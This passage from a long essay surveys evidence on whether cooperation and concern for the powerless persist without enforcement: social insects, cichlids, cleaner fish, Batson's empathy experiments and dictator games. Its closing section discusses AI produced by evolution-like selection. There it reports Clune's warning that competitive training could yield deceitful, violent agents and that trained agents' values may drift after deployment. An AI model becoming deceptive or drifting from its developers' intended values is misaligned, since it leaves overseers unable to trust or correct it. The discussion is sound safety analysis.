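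Policing stops when a colony loses its queen and can't replace her. The workers then raise a last batch of males from their own eggs before the colony dies out. About 40 per cent of honeybee workers lay in these colonies, at least 400 times the share in colonies with a queen. The others keep working, although the colony is less efficient because the layers fight and produce more eggs than it can raise. So most workers still don't breed when nobody stops them. But losing the queen also means there are no new sisters to raise, which gives the workers less reason to work, so this isn't a clean test of enforcement.

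In 2006 Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers tried to reproduce in species that policed eggs more effectively. More workers tried to reproduce in species whose workers were more closely related, although Hamilton's rule predicts that close relatives should be more willing to give up their own reproduction. In queenless colonies, by contrast, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related.

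The reversal occurs because relatedness affects egg-laying directly, by making it more worthwhile to raise other workers' young, and indirectly, by making policing less worthwhile. On the same scale as before, a queen's son counts as 0.5 to a worker and another worker's son as r. If r is below 0.5, workers gain by eating one another's eggs and sparing the queen's. If r is 0.75, they gain by letting one another's sons live. Policing therefore tends to be strictest where workers are least related, and while the queen is alive this outweighs the direct effect of relatedness. Once policing stops, only the direct effect remains. Data from 90 species of ants, bees and wasps fit this explanation. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent in species whose workers are more closely related to one another's. Relatedness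 can't be the only reason for policing, though, since workers also police eggs in some species whose queens mate once.

Policing works mainly over generations, because eating an egg doesn't punish the worker that laid it but selection removes the tendency to lay eggs that won't survive. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call the result "acquiescence". In their model, a worker never benefits from laying if policing destroys more than 99.8 per cent of workers' eggs in a honeybee colony of 35,000, or 97.7 per cent in a hornet colony of 400. The honeybee threshold is so high partly because one idle worker hardly affects a large colony, so even a tiny chance of a surviving son can favour laying. Honeybee workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs but are the mothers of only 0.1 per cent of adult males, which suggests that policing is about 99 per cent effective,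 slightly too low to remove every worker's reason to lay.

Acquiescence is also reversible. When a honeybee queen dies, workers can start to lay eggs within their own lifetimes, even though policing has kept nearly all their ancestors from benefiting from laying. Selection could presumably maintain this response because colonies have always lost queens from time to time. If enforcement had never failed, keeping the ability to respond would have given workers no advantage.

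Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* provide another test, because their workers can't control which larvae become queens. Honeybee workers do so by controlling how much each larva eats, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, close to what the theory predicts if each larva follows its own genetic interest. A colony needs only one or two queens a year, and the workers kill the rest. So when nobody can prevent it, up to a fifth of female larvae develop in a way that harms the colony, even though they are as closely related as sisters in a colony can normally be.

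### Cichlid fish that work for their place

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of enforcement from those of the species' other differences. García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024), in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, varied enforcement and kinship within one species, the African cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*. A dominant pair breeds, and smaller fish, some of them relatives, help by tending the eggs and digging sand out of the shelter. According to the "pay-to-stay" hypothesis, the helpers do this work in exchange for living safely in the breeders' territory.

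Each experimental group had two breeders and one helper, which was either related or unrelated to them. After the female laid eggs, the researchers covered them with a mesh cage that only the helper could enter. They then either let the helper tend the eggs for half an hour or kept it out with a finer mesh. In the final stage, the helper could reach the eggs again, and the researchers either left the breeders free to attack it or confined them in tubes. Every group went through all four combinations.

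Breeders were more aggressive towards helpers that the researchers had prevented from helping. These helpers then tended the eggs more than usual, but only if they were within the breeders' reach. Breeders attacked related helpers less, and related helpers did less to compensate for the care they hadn't given. Before the researchers intervened, related and unrelated helpers had tended the eggs about equally, although breeders were more aggressive towards the unrelated ones. Kinship seems to have replaced some of the coercion. Unrelated helpers also did more digging, which can raise a fish's metabolic rate sixfold.

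Helpers tended the eggs in about 80 per cent of the final trials. The breeders were confined in half of those trials, so helpers must have provided some care in at least 60 per cent of the trials with confined breeders. But the confinement was brief, and these fish had always lived with breeders that could attack them. Helpers might behave differently if the breeders lost that power permanently.

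In this species, it is mostly the strong who enforce cooperation on the weak. A helper can leave, but it can't punish a breeder that mistreats it. Breeders tolerate helpers only while they need them and may otherwise drive them out. They are more lenient with their own offspring but still make them work. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give a harsher example from meerkats. If a subordinate female is pregnant at the same time as the dominant female, the dominant female attacks her and temporarily drives her out, which usually makes her lose the litter.

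### Cleaner fish and clients that can't retaliate

Kinship plays no part in cooperation between species. The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, eats parasites off larger "client" fish on coral reefs, and may do this more than 2,000 times a day. But it prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin. Clients often jolt when a cleaner cheats by biting off mucus, so researchers count jolts to estimate how much it cheats.

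Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report how cleaners treat clients with different options. "Choosy" clients can reach several cleaning stations and switch cleaners, while "resident" clients have access to only one station, so they chase a cleaner that cheats.

| Client | What it can do about cheating | Jolts per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Eat the cleaner | 0 (median) |
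| Client that chased the cleaner last time | Chase it again | 0 (median) |
| Single fish from two species that often travel in schools | Leave | About 5 |
| The same species, visiting in a large school | Leave, but lose the school | About 20 |
| Anaesthetised fish | Nothing | Can't jolt, but most cleaners scraped its skin |

The anaesthetised fish had no parasites, and the cleaners could have eaten prawn instead. The school results come from unpublished observations. Bshary and Noë suggest that each fish in a school stays because the others do, even when the cleaner cheats. Leaving and chasing seem to work about equally well, since choosy clients, which leave, jolted about as often as resident clients of similar size, which chase.

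Cleaners also cheated less when more choosy clients were nearby, but the number of residents nearby made no clear difference. Choosy clients can go elsewhere if they see a cleaner cheat, while residents have to use the same cleaner. This resembles indirect reciprocity, but a good reputation helps the cleaner only with clients that have an alternative.

Restraint can briefly outlast punishment. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) offered 24 cleaner fish plastic plates with pieces of prawn, which the fish preferred, and pieces made with fish flakes. When fish in one group ate prawn, the plate withdrew, as a choosy client would. In another group, the plate chased them, as a resident client would. A control group could eat what it liked. After six training sessions, each fish was tested once with a plate that didn't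 react. The control fish preferred prawn even more strongly than before training, while both trained groups ate less of it than they had before training.

The trained fish couldn't have known that the new plate was harmless until they tried to cheat it. One test also can't show how long their restraint would have lasted. The same difficulty arises with the fearful sharer that hasn't noticed its partner's weakness.

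Cleaner fish that need their clients less don't necessarily treat them worse. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) found that well-fed cleaners made clients jolt less than hungry ones did. A well-fed cleaner needs another meal less, but it also gains less from a mouthful of mucus, and clients are as likely as ever to leave or chase it. In experiments with plates, however, well-fed cleaners showed more restraint only when the preferred food wasn't too tempting. So they behaved better because they had less to gain by cheating, and that wouldn't protect a client whose cleaner was strongly tempted.

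*Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* describes 1,028 cleanings, and no client was seen to attack a shrimp in any of them. About 60 per cent of the cleanings involved no sign of cheating. The clients could still have punished shrimps by leaving, or the shrimps may have had little to gain by cheating. Either way, not all cleaners behave as the wrasse does.

### How much cooperation enforcement explains

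Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, argue that enforcement is important at every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species. Some stretches of DNA harm the organism by copying themselves around its genome, and other genes evolve to silence them. The bobtail squid houses glowing bacteria in a light organ and suppresses strains that don't produce light. Hardly any of the bacteria cheat, even though each squid has to acquire its own rather than inherit them from its parents, so the two partners don't reproduce together.

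Ågren and colleagues also built mathematical models of six such systems, and enforcement evolved in all of them under a wide range of conditions. They expect that where enforcement is impossible, cooperation is less likely to increase and may decline. But they don't claim that enforcement is always the main cause of cooperation, and they note that their survey covers only systems in which someone has looked for enforcement. They also point out that enforcement is easier when one partner has more power than the other, as when a host controls its bacteria. A weak partner that needs to restrain a strong one doesn't have this advantage.

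How broad the claim is depends partly on how enforcement is defined. Ågren and colleagues count any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfishness within a cooperative alliance, including choosing better partners and rewarding good ones. In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) objected that the everyday meaning of the word is narrower. They would reserve it for manipulation by force that benefits one party and harms the other, and they distinguish harming a partner from giving it incentives. Ågren and colleagues replied that harm and incentives can have the same effect, since a host can favour useful bacteria by feeding them or by poisoning their rivals.

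On the narrower definition, a client that swims away from a cheating cleaner isn't enforcing anything, so enforcement explains less. The broader definition is more useful for asking what happens when an agent outgrows its partners, because the agent may no longer need to fear their attacks or their departure. But that definition also covers restraints that don't depend on a partner's strength. For example, many animal cells destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged, which helps prevent cancer. Elephants have extra copies of a gene involved in this response, and die of cancer less often than humans do. Selection can favour such self-sacrifice because the other cells in the body carry nearly all the same genes.

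### Parents and helpless young

Parental care is the clearest evidence that selection can produce help for the powerless, and Sober and Wilson based their argument for terminal concern on it. Many fish and birds guard their eggs, which are even more powerless than human infants, and many animals feed their young for weeks or years. Chicks can beg, but begging gets food only from a parent that already responds to it.

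Parental care has limits, however. Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal, and eat some of them if the carcass can't feed them all. Fish that guard eggs sometimes eat them, and may eat the whole clutch if it is small. Giant pandas that have twins in the wild usually raise only one. In many human societies, parents have abandoned or killed newborns, often because the mother had no support or already had another infant to feed.

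Kinship explains both the care and much of the neglect. A parent is equally related to its present and future offspring, so selection favours caring for a brood if this saves more young than the parent loses from later broods. Suppose caring for a brood of chicks means having one fewer surviving chick in future. In a good year, care might save two chicks that would otherwise die, so selection favours staying. In a bad year, the chicks are just as closely related to the parent and just as powerless, but care might save only half a chick on average, so selection favours leaving.

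Parental abandonment shows that care for the powerless can depend heavily on what the carer must give up, even when the carer is a parent. A parent that abandons its young may still have terminal concern for them.

More distant relatives have less protection. In many species of bees and wasps, queens eat eggs laid by their worker daughters because a queen is twice as closely related to her own sons as to the grandsons those eggs would become. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, which frees them from her policing.

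Animals can also care for individuals that are neither related to them nor able to retaliate. Workers of the dwarf honeybee *Apis florea* sometimes enter an unrelated colony that has lost its queen and stopped policing, and lay eggs there for its workers to raise. Cuckoos similarly leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Selection can eventually act against this care, and some host birds have evolved the ability to recognise a strange egg and throw it out.

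## What people do when helping no longer pays

Experimenters can tell people, but not fish, that nobody will find out what they chose. They can also offer people an easier way to get whatever reward they might be helping for, which is the removal test in a laboratory. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues began doing this around 1980 to find out whether people ever want another person's good for its own sake. Economists use a simpler method. They give people money and record how much they share with strangers who can do nothing for them.

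### Sympathy when it is easy to leave

People who feel for someone in need are more likely to help, and egoists can accept this. Batson calls the feeling "empathy", meaning warm emotions directed at the other person, such as compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from "personal distress", which includes feeling alarmed, anxious or upset. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces a terminal desire to relieve the other person's need. The most popular rival explanation is that empathy is itself unpleasant and people help to stop feeling it.

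Someone who helps a victim only to stop feeling bad could also walk away, as Batson and Shaw (1991) point out in *Evidence for Altruism*. Walking away wouldn't satisfy an altruist, because it does nothing for the victim. Batson's experiments therefore compare people who feel a lot of empathy with people who feel little, and vary how easily they can leave. If everyone helps only to relieve their own distress, an easy exit should reduce helping in both groups, whereas Batson's explanation predicts a reduction only among people who feel little empathy.

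In a 1981 experiment, 44 women students watched another student, Elaine, apparently get electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. Elaine was an accomplice on videotape. She appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused they could leave, while others expected that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very like the student's own or very unlike them. The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks.

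| | Elaine is unlike the student (low empathy) | Elaine is like the student (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Student can leave | 18% | 91% |
| Student must keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Each group had only 11 students, so 91 per cent is ten people. But Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in several more experiments, using different victims and different ways of making it hard to leave.

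They also found that when the shocks were described as "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who felt a lot of empathy helped less if they could leave. A student's desire to avoid a few painful shocks was apparently stronger than her concern for a stranger she had just met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with Batson's hypothesis, which doesn't say that the desire to help is stronger than every other desire.

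An egoist can reply that leaving the room wouldn't have relieved the students who sympathised with Elaine, because they would have expected to keep thinking about her. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some people to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget easily.

### Guilt, praise and low spirits

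Other selfish explanations propose different rewards. Each makes a prediction about people who feel a lot of empathy, which Batson's hypothesis denies.

| What empathy might make people want | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| To avoid blame from others | They help less if nobody will know that they refused |
| To avoid guilt | They help less if they have a good excuse |
| To earn praise or feel proud | They are disappointed if the problem goes away without them |
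| To share the other person's joy | They prefer to hear from people who are likely to recover |
| To cheer themselves up | They help less if something else is about to cheer them up |

In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested whether fear of blame explains why people who feel empathy help. Female students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. In one condition, the experimenter and Janet would both know if a student refused. In the other, nobody would know, and Janet would never learn that the student had been asked. Students who felt more empathy for Janet offered more help in both conditions. However, the two studies had only 22 and 32 participants, and Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) object that this is too few to show whether secrecy changes the effect of empathy.

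To test whether people help only to avoid guilt, Batson's group gave them excuses not to help. In one version, people could offer to take someone else's shocks but first had to pass a qualifying test, which some were told most students fail. Someone who wanted only a clear conscience could then volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. When they believed the test was hard, people with little empathy did worse on it, while those with a lot of empathy did better.

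In the test for pride, experimenters led people to expect that they could save someone from shocks, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. People who felt a lot of empathy were as pleased by this as if they had saved the person themselves. In the test for shared joy, people read that someone in need had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by the time of a second interview, then chose whether to hear that interview. If they were seeking joy, more of them should have chosen to hear it as the odds improved, but those with high empathy showed no such trend.

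The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed the last explanation in the table, that empathy makes people sad and helping cheers them up. Batson's group told some people that, whether or not they helped, they would soon watch a kind of video that causes "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure". Among people with high empathy, those expecting the video helped as much as those who weren't. Cialdini and Mark Schaller ran a similar experiment and thought it favoured the mood explanation, though they admitted the evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw concluded that the mood explanation was probably wrong, but added that they might be mistaken.

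Cialdini and colleagues (1997) later made a more radical objection, that people help those with whom they feel "oneness". If someone sees a friend as partly herself, helping the friend may be a way of helping herself. The researchers measured oneness by asking people which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how far they would use the word "we" for it. In three studies, oneness seemed to lead to helping and empathy seemed to play no part. Batson and his colleagues criticised the methods and ran two experiments in which empathy did seem to lead to helping.

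Choosing a pair of overlapping circles to represent a friendship is also very different from believing that you and your friend are the same person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the one who spends the money at 70. Hardly anybody thinks of a friend that way, and May remarks that a person who believed he existed in two bodies at once would be delusional. Oneness seems more useful for predicting whom people will care about than for showing that their concern is self-interest. Concern that depends on oneness could be terminal even if it ends when the other person stops seeming like one of "us".

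### Whether there is always another reward

Sober and Wilson were not convinced by the experiment with the cheerful video. "When we are sad, we usually are sad about something in particular", they write, so a student who is sad about Elaine may not expect a film to cheer her up. She may help Elaine because only that will relieve her own sadness. The experiments hadn't excluded this possibility, so they thought psychology had not refuted egoism.

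May replies that if such a student wanted only to feel better, she would have to believe that helping was the only way. But people know that many things can improve their mood, and the students in the experiment had good reason to think that the video would. May compares the experiment to telling half of a group a joke and then letting everyone choose a television programme. If those who heard the joke chose more comedies, we would conclude that it had made them want a comedy. It would be odd to say that they wanted any kind of entertainment and had somehow come to believe that only a comedy could provide it.

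The other possibility is that she wants her sadness about Elaine to be relieved specifically by Elaine's getting help. That would explain why the video is no substitute. But then she can't get what she wants unless Elaine benefits, so on May's account her desire isn't egoistic. It is the same kind of desire as Nate's desire to be the one who rescues Brenda.

The first half of this reply is less secure than the second. Stich's hedonist parents have the kind of fixed belief that May finds implausible, and if selection had made that belief unresponsive to evidence, telling people about a pleasant video wouldn't change it. The second half succeeds against egoism, but it leaves open a strange desire, in which a student wants relief from her own sadness through Elaine's getting help. A student with that desire might have no reason to help if she never became sad, and might be glad of a pill that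 prevented the sadness. A student who simply wanted Elaine to be well would still want that after taking the pill. May accepts that the experiments don't yet show which of these desires people have.

Cialdini also objected to what he called Batson's "one-at-a-time pattern of assault" on the selfish explanations. Fear of blame might motivate helping in one experiment and low spirits in another, so ruling out each explanation separately wouldn't rule out a combination of them. Batson replies that the experiments are similar enough to need a single explanation, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

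Religious belief is harder to exclude, because people who think an all-knowing God punishes the callous have a selfish reason to help even in secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has tested this explanation systematically. Some indirect evidence comes from research on "extraordinary altruists", such as people who give a kidney to a stranger. PsyPost's *New psychology research provides insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* (2022) reports that they are less cynical about humanity than other people, and that belief in a higher power did not predict their altruism. The study was correlational, and such people are too rare to tell us much about the students in Batson's experiments.

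### Whether the findings hold up

Most of Batson's experiments were small, and many well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate with more people, but the link between empathy and helping has replicated. *Digital Altruists* (2018), a preregistered study with 680 online participants, produced findings that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as "unambiguously supportive" of the link.

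The evidence that empathy causes the helping is less solid. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the Janet Arnold experiment with 280 undergraduates. Students who reported more empathy helped more, but instructions to imagine Janet's feelings didn't significantly increase helping. People who feel more empathy may therefore help more for some other reason, such as a stronger sense of duty. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* similarly found, in three experiments with 1,188 people, that manipulating empathy made no difference to how people learned by trial and error which choices benefited a real person in need. McCauley and colleagues also found that secrecy didn't significantly reduce helping, which counts against the idea that people help only to avoid blame.

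The instructions may change empathy so little that any effect on helping is hard to detect. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) combined 177 results from 85 papers. People told to stay objective reported less empathy than people given no instructions, but people told to imagine the victim's feelings didn't report significantly more. So Batson's "high empathy" groups probably felt what most people feel anyway, and his "low empathy" groups were probably suppressing it, with limited success. In one large experiment, people without instructions rated their empathy at 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people trying to stay objective rated theirs at 5.07.

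Concern for a sufferer therefore seems to be the normal response, at least in these experiments, which typically present a single victim who belongs to the participant's own group and can be helped. McAuliffe and colleagues cite other work in which people felt less concern for outsiders and were more likely to enjoy a rival group's misfortune than to pity it.

### Sharing money with a stranger

Economists use a simpler method, the dictator game, to remove the rewards of helping. An experimenter gives one player some money, often $10, and lets that player decide how much to pass to another, who has no say. The two usually don't meet or learn each other's names, so a player who wants only money should keep it all. Christoph Engel's 2011 survey, *Dictator Games*, covered more than 600 versions and found that players gave about 28 per cent of the money on average. Just over a third gave nothing.

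The experimenter can usually see what each player does, though. In 1994 the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran a "double blind" version that hid the choices from the experimenter too. Each dictator took an envelope containing ten dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, removed any ten items in private, and returned the envelope sealed. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether an envelope returned without money came from someone who had kept it all. About 64 per cent of the dictators left nothing, and only 8 per cent left $4 or more. In an ordinary version by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, published the same year, only about a fifth kept everything. But *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* (2012), by Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder, compared games with and without this protection and found no difference in generosity, so the size of the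 effect is uncertain.

Giving also depends on what else the rules allow. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share or keep, and 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything, and when they could take $5, only 10 per cent did. If dictators simply valued the stranger's income at a fixed rate, the option to take money should not have stopped them from giving it. More probably, they were trying to avoid the meanest available choice, and keeping the extra $5 no longer looked mean when they could have taken the other player's money. List also found that when both players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took, which looks more like respect for property than concern for the stranger.

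Some people give only because someone is expecting it. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Dana, Cain and Dawes let players who had already decided how to divide $10 leave the game with $9. The other player would then get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third took this offer across two studies. They could have stayed and kept all $10 if they wanted only money, or given $1 and kept $9 if they wanted the stranger to have some. Instead, they paid a dollar to avoid both sharing and disappointing anyone. Almost nobody paid to leave in another version, where the recipients would never know about the game in any case because the researchers added any gift to their pay for a different task.

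People in a laboratory know they are being studied, even when the experiment is double-blind. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, ran an experiment at bus stops in Las Vegas. An accomplice who claimed to be in a hurry gave people $20 in casino chips while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips with the stranger, even when the accomplice mentioned that they could, but people who knew they were in an experiment did share.

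People often help a stranger who has lost something, even when they could profit by not helping. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and his colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner 40 per cent of the time when the wallet had no money in it, and 51 per cent of the time when it held about $13 in local money. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the figure rose to 72 per cent. Employees probably didn't want to feel like thieves, and some may have worried about getting caught. But they contacted the owner about nine percentage points more often when the wallet also contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. Concern for the owner explains that difference more easily than fear of feeling like a thief does.

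### How much witnesses matter

In a 2006 experiment, Melissa Bateson and her colleagues put a picture above the box where university staff paid for their tea and coffee. Staff paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as when it showed flowers. Many researchers took this as a sign that people react to the slightest hint of a witness. But Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017) and found that pictured eyes affected neither how much people gave nor whether they gave. A 2019 review by Dear, Dutton and Fox found that eyes may do more to discourage littering and theft.

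Real observers have a modest effect on how people behave. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously or cooperatively, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The effect was stronger when someone was present to watch and when real money was at stake.

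An average can hide situations in which people care a great deal about witnesses. Yamamoto and Hashimoto gave each of 100 Japanese students 500 yen to share with someone else. Some heard that the other person had just lost 400 yen through bad luck. Some believed that the recipient would learn what they had decided, while others believed that the recipient wouldn't know there was a decision.

| | Recipient had no loss | Recipient lost 400 yen |
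|---|---|---|
| Recipient will know | 192 yen | 318 yen |
| Recipient won't know | 229 yen | 210 yen |

Students gave more to a recipient who had suffered bad luck only when the recipient would see their choice. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that people respond to misfortune because they care about their reputation. Batson would predict the opposite. But the students who heard about the loss didn't report more concern than the others, and those whose choice the recipient would see didn't report thinking more about their reputation. Losing 400 yen is also a small misfortune compared with Elaine's. Reputation doesn't easily explain the bottom row, where students gave more than 40 per cent of the money to someone who would never know where it came from.

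These experiments remove witnesses for an hour at most, and participants bring habits from ordinary life, where others usually do find out how they behaved. *Experience With Anonymous Interactions Reduces Intuitive Cooperation*, a 2018 paper from the psychologist Michael McCullough's laboratory, suggests that these habits weaken as anonymity becomes familiar. People might therefore be less generous after years of acting without consequences than they are in a double-blind game. On the other hand, sharing a windfall with an unknown student may not engage whatever concern people have for those they know, or for someone in pain.

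### When the other person is powerless

Unlike the recipient in a dictator game, the second player in an ultimatum game can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, well above what dictators give, so a good part of their fairness comes from the other player's power to refuse.

Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less Power or Powerless?*, studied the cases in between with a game in which a refusal shrinks both shares by a proportion the experimenters can vary. If the proposer offers 20 out of 100 and a refusal shrinks both shares by a tenth, refusing takes 2 from the recipient and 8 from the proposer, which is a weak threat. Proposers offered less as the recipient's power declined, consistent with the calculations about enforcement in an earlier section. But when the recipient had no power at all, proposers offered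 more again. They seem to have stopped thinking of the exchange as a bargain and begun to feel responsible for the other person. Recipients didn't expect this, and would rather have had a little power than none.

If this holds more widely, the weaker party may be in more danger while it is losing power than after it has lost all of it. A partner who can still retaliate slightly gets neither the respect shown to an equal nor the sympathy shown to someone helpless. But the proposers were dividing small sums and had nothing else to gain from the recipient. Powerful people have often treated the helpless much worse when they wanted their victims' land or labour.

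*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, reports two studies in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could earn more by making choices that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders made more of these choices when they had more followers, and also when they had more options. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The extortion experiment described earlier had a similar result.

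Experiments in which people only think about power are less reliable. A widely cited 2006 study found that people who recalled having power over someone became worse at seeing things from another's point of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the study's experiments at many universities for *Many Labs 3* and did not find the effect. Claims that rich people are less generous have also held up poorly. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered envelopes containing money to households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them than poor ones, but, like the well-fed cleaner fish, they had less to gain by keeping the money. Once the researchers allowed for how much more the poor needed it, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared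 about others.

So being able to profit from power leads many people to treat others worse, but power alone doesn't reliably make people callous. In all these experiments, someone else had made the rules and could enforce them, and no one was given lasting power.

### Help for those who can't repay

Outside the laboratory, people pay vets to treat injured wildlife, send money to famine victims they will never meet, and occasionally give a kidney to a stranger. The beneficiaries can't return the favour or punish a refusal, although the helper's friends may hear about the good deed.

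One explanation is that these feelings evolved for children and spread to others who resemble them. Batson and Shaw model attachment in general on a parent's attachment to a child, and note that people readily extend it, as when they adopt. In a 2005 experiment by Batson and others, students felt more sympathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured student. If sympathy had evolved for exchange with equals, they should have felt more for the student, the only one of the four likely to repay them soon. On this explanation, help for animals is a by-product that selection has not removed because it seldom left people with many fewer surviving children.

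Young children's behaviour suggests that some willingness to help without reward develops early. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes studies in which 18-month-old toddlers crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy to do it. They helped when their parents were out of the room, and there is some evidence that rewarding them made them less inclined to help later. They may still have wanted approval, or have learned to help from earlier rewards, but children seem to start managing their reputations in a sophisticated way only later.

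Reasoning, as well as sympathy, can lead people to help distant strangers. Law and colleagues (2026) compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers with 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the money they give to charity, and 176 similar people from the general population. The organ donors tended to score higher on empathy and the effective altruists on reasoning. Each ability independently predicted more help for people outside one's own circle. Someone who reasons that a distant child's life matters as much as a neighbour's may be acting on a principle, which Batson calls principlism, or may have come to care about more people by thinking about whom their concern left out.

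Admiration could also be a reward, since people tend to praise those who give away a kidney. But impartial generosity can count against a person. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues note that most people prefer friends and partners who favour them over strangers, and expect impartial altruists to be worse at close relationships. They studied 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and the donors' closest friends and relatives didn't report worse relationships.

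Such donors are rare. Most people become steadily less generous as social distance increases, and their concern for the powerless is selective. Many who would pay a vet to save a dog also eat pigs, which are just as unable to retaliate.

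## Artificial agents: selected by breeders or by competition

Human sympathy evolved under conditions nobody chose, but people who build artificial agents can at least partly choose what the agents compete at and which ones to copy, so they might be able to select for concern for others. Whether they can has become a practical question because some researchers want to produce general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans, through a process much like evolution.

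### Growing a mind instead of designing one

In 2019, most AI researchers were trying to discover the parts of intelligence one by one and combine them later. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm" instead. It would learn how to structure an artificial brain, how that brain should learn, and which environments to train it in. He thought this could work mainly because Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind. The algorithm wouldn't have to breed a population. It could also adjust one system in small steps, as long as it kept whatever scored better.

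Clune warned that AI produced this way is less likely to share human values than AI that people build piece by piece. A researcher who imitated the competitive conditions of life on Earth might get violent, jealous and deceitful agents, because those traits help agents win in such a world. The researcher might not realise that its rules encouraged them. And if fierce competition proved the fastest route to general intelligence, some people would take it despite the danger.

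The proposal now has funding. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains that he co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence partly because he thinks someone will build self-improving AI anyway. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. An existing system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, has one of them rewrite its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that such systems have mostly improved themselves only at coding, where a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. The paper tries to extend the method to other tasks.

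Another company, Softmax, wants to select for cooperation directly. Its *Scaling Alignment* describes training many agents together in simple game-like worlds, where each must learn its role from the others. The first goal is for small groups of agents to learn to align with one another.

But an environment that rewards cooperation doesn't determine what its agents will want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but people want food and sex, and many overeat or use birth control. Similarly, agents that succeed by cooperating might come to want their partners to do well, or they might want approval or a good score. Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap can be good as well as dangerous, since love,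 justice and most other things people value would disappear if people cared only about reproducing. The next section discusses Nate Soares's argument about whether a different process would arrive at anything like kindness.

Agents' values may also change after training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that the values of an open-ended system emerge from interactions among its parts and can keep changing throughout its lifetime. A group that cooperated when its developers tested it might therefore no longer cooperate a year later.

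### Whether competition favours selfish AI

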